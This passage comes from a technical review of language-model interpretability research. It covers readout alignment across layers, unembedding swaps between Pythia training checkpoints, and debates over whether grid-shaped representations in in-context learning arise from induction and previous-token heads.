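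The difference in depth is a more robust result. Function vectors generally worked best in the early or middle layers, while the logit lens decoded answers only in much later layers, if at all. Where both worked, the median gap was 12 layers. The same function vector has to produce Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan, so it can't contain the answer, and its effect must depend on what the later layers do with it.

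This matters for any attempt to measure alignment at intermediate layers. Suppose that the layers after layer $k$ act roughly as a linear map $J$ on small changes to the hidden state. As in the four-state example, applying a linear map to the hidden states is equivalent to applying its transpose to the readout, so the direction that matters at layer $k$ is $J^{\top}\ell$. The logit lens and Yang and colleagues' directional scores use $\ell$ instead, which can be very different. Low alignment at layer 20 may simply mean that the later layers haven't yet translated the hidden state into the form that the unembedding uses. The late rise in alignment that accompanies successful few-shot prompts is still informative, especially when researchers compare different prompts at the same layer. But the last layer is the only one where these measures use the direction that determines the answer.

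### Swapping in unembeddings from other stages of training

A more direct test of the readout is to replace it while holding the hidden states fixed. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Read Out* using Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints (copies of the model saved throughout training). They took the final hidden states from one checkpoint and scored them with the unembedding from another.

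For example, an early version of Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". With the unembedding from the end of training, the same hidden state gave "are". Across similar phrases, using the final unembedding raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5% for hidden states from training step 1,000. The comparison considered only the two verb forms, so other tokens couldn't affect the result.

He and colleagues rotated the finished unembedding as a whole to match the early one as closely as possible, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves all the distances between the word vectors, so anything the unembedding had learned about how words relate to one another would survive. The improvement from using the finished unembedding therefore depended on how the whole set of word vectors was oriented relative to the hidden states, and was not simply due to the unembedding having learned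 more about grammar. This again makes alignment a relation between the unembedding and the hidden states.

In Pythia-6.9B, the gap between the accuracy of a linear probe and that of the model's own unembedding was largest around step 512. The probe classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the unembedding chose the verb at chance level, as did the best unembedding from any other intermediate checkpoint. The unembedding's later development would therefore not have been enough without a change in the hidden states.

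For general text prediction, the unembedding lagged behind the layers before it. When He and colleagues combined Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 with the unembedding from step 1,000, the average prediction error on Wikipedia text in nine languages fell by 1.50 nats (a unit of log probability). With hidden states from step 512, it fell by only 0.15 nats.

They also trained models with 31 million parameters, varying how fast the unembedding learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the model's answers caught up with what a probe could decode. The models' final prediction errors were nearly the same. This shows that how fast the unembedding learns can affect the gap between the model's answers and the probe's. However, changing that speed also changes the hidden states the model learns, and they ran each setting only once.

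The lag mostly disappeared later in training. Once the unembedding had developed, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with its own unembedding or one from a neighbouring checkpoint, and on several tasks the models' answers became about as accurate as the probes'. He and colleagues did not study few-shot prompts, and the clearest gaps they found were in roughly the first 1% of training. Few-shot experiments use fully trained models, so an undertrained unembedding is unlikely to explain why one set of demonstrations works and another doesn't.

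### Structure that models encode but don't use

For a model to use information, the information must be aligned with the unembedding, and later layers and later tokens must also be able to use what the model has represented earlier in the text. Work on grids of words shows how they can fail to do so.

The grid task that Lepori and colleagues used comes from a 2025 study by Park and colleagues, who gave a language model long random walks over a four-by-four grid of words, such as "apple bird milk sand". The model's hidden states took on the structure of the grid shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. Park and colleagues concluded that this reorganisation allowed the model to do the task.

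Lepori and colleagues found that models could continue such a walk directly but often failed to do so in a separate turn. To check whether a worse grid was the cause, they measured how well the hidden states $h_i$ reflected it with a normalised Dirichlet energy,

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The value is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It was about the same in both cases, and longer sequences didn't solve the problem.

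The best few-shot accuracy, about 40%, is less impressive when the rule is to move one cell down, because a model could score about 30% on grids by picking any word that appeared next to the query in the sequence. This shortcut doesn't work for a rule that moves two cells, because words two cells apart never appear next to each other in the sequence. Lepori and colleagues also put complete solved examples at the start of the prompt, in case it was unclear that the rule concerned the grid, but the models still did poorly.

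Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better when the words were arranged in a line. But the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid explicitly, so they were able to infer the rule from the examples. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

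Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the learned structure available to earlier layers might help. This fits how transformers work, because the early layers at later tokens can't access a grid that appears only in the late layers at one token, even if a probe can decode it clearly.

Another possibility is that the models didn't need the grid. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Park and colleagues' model was only recalling pairs of words. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction circuit can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words are always neighbours on the grid, so this rule always gives a valid answer.

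To test this, Arditi disabled heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much probability the model gave to valid next words:

| Heads disabled | Probability of a valid next word | Grid in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Clear |
| 32 induction heads | About 40% | Still clear |
| 32 previous-token heads | About 30% | Disrupted |
| 32 random heads | About 85% | Not reported |

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in classification, where removing induction heads made the answers much worse but left the classes almost as separable as before.

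Arditi also explains how the grid could arise as a by-product. Previous-token heads mix information about the preceding word into each word's hidden state, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. In a toy model, each word starts with a random vector $e_i$. Adding the average vector of its neighbours, $N(i)$, gives

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j.$$

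A short calculation, which isn't in the post, shows why this produces a grid. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. After mixing, two neighbouring words in the middle of the grid have a cosine of about 0.4, because each now contains a quarter of the other. Diagonally adjacent words in the middle share two neighbours and have a cosine of about 0.1. Words three or more steps apart share nothing, so their cosine is still about zero. Similarity therefore falls with distance on the grid, although nothing in the calculation represents the grid as a whole.

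This account would also explain why the models struggled to answer in a separate turn. When a model continues the walk directly, the current token is the last word of the walk, and looking up what followed that word earlier gives one of its neighbours on the grid. In a separate turn, the current token is a formatting marker, so the same lookup gives nothing useful. But the toy model is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text, while the grid becomes clear only after many words. Arditi acknowledges that simple mixing doesn't explain this delay.

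*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication by jackransome, supports a position between the two. Removing the three dimensions that best captured the grid reduced the probability of valid next words from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Disabling 32 of the heads that copy earlier words reduced the probability to 28%, and removing the grid dimensions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. jackransome concludes that the geometry is an important part of how these heads do the task, though not the only part.

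This experiment can't fully settle the dispute, because the three dimensions it removes are among those in which the 16 words differ most. Removing them makes the current word harder to identify, and an induction circuit needs that information to look up what followed the word earlier. A cleaner intervention would change the relative positions of the words' representations while keeping each word equally easy to identify. Class geometry in few-shot prompts needs the same kind of test, particularly when researchers measure it at the tokens of a sentence but the model answers later.
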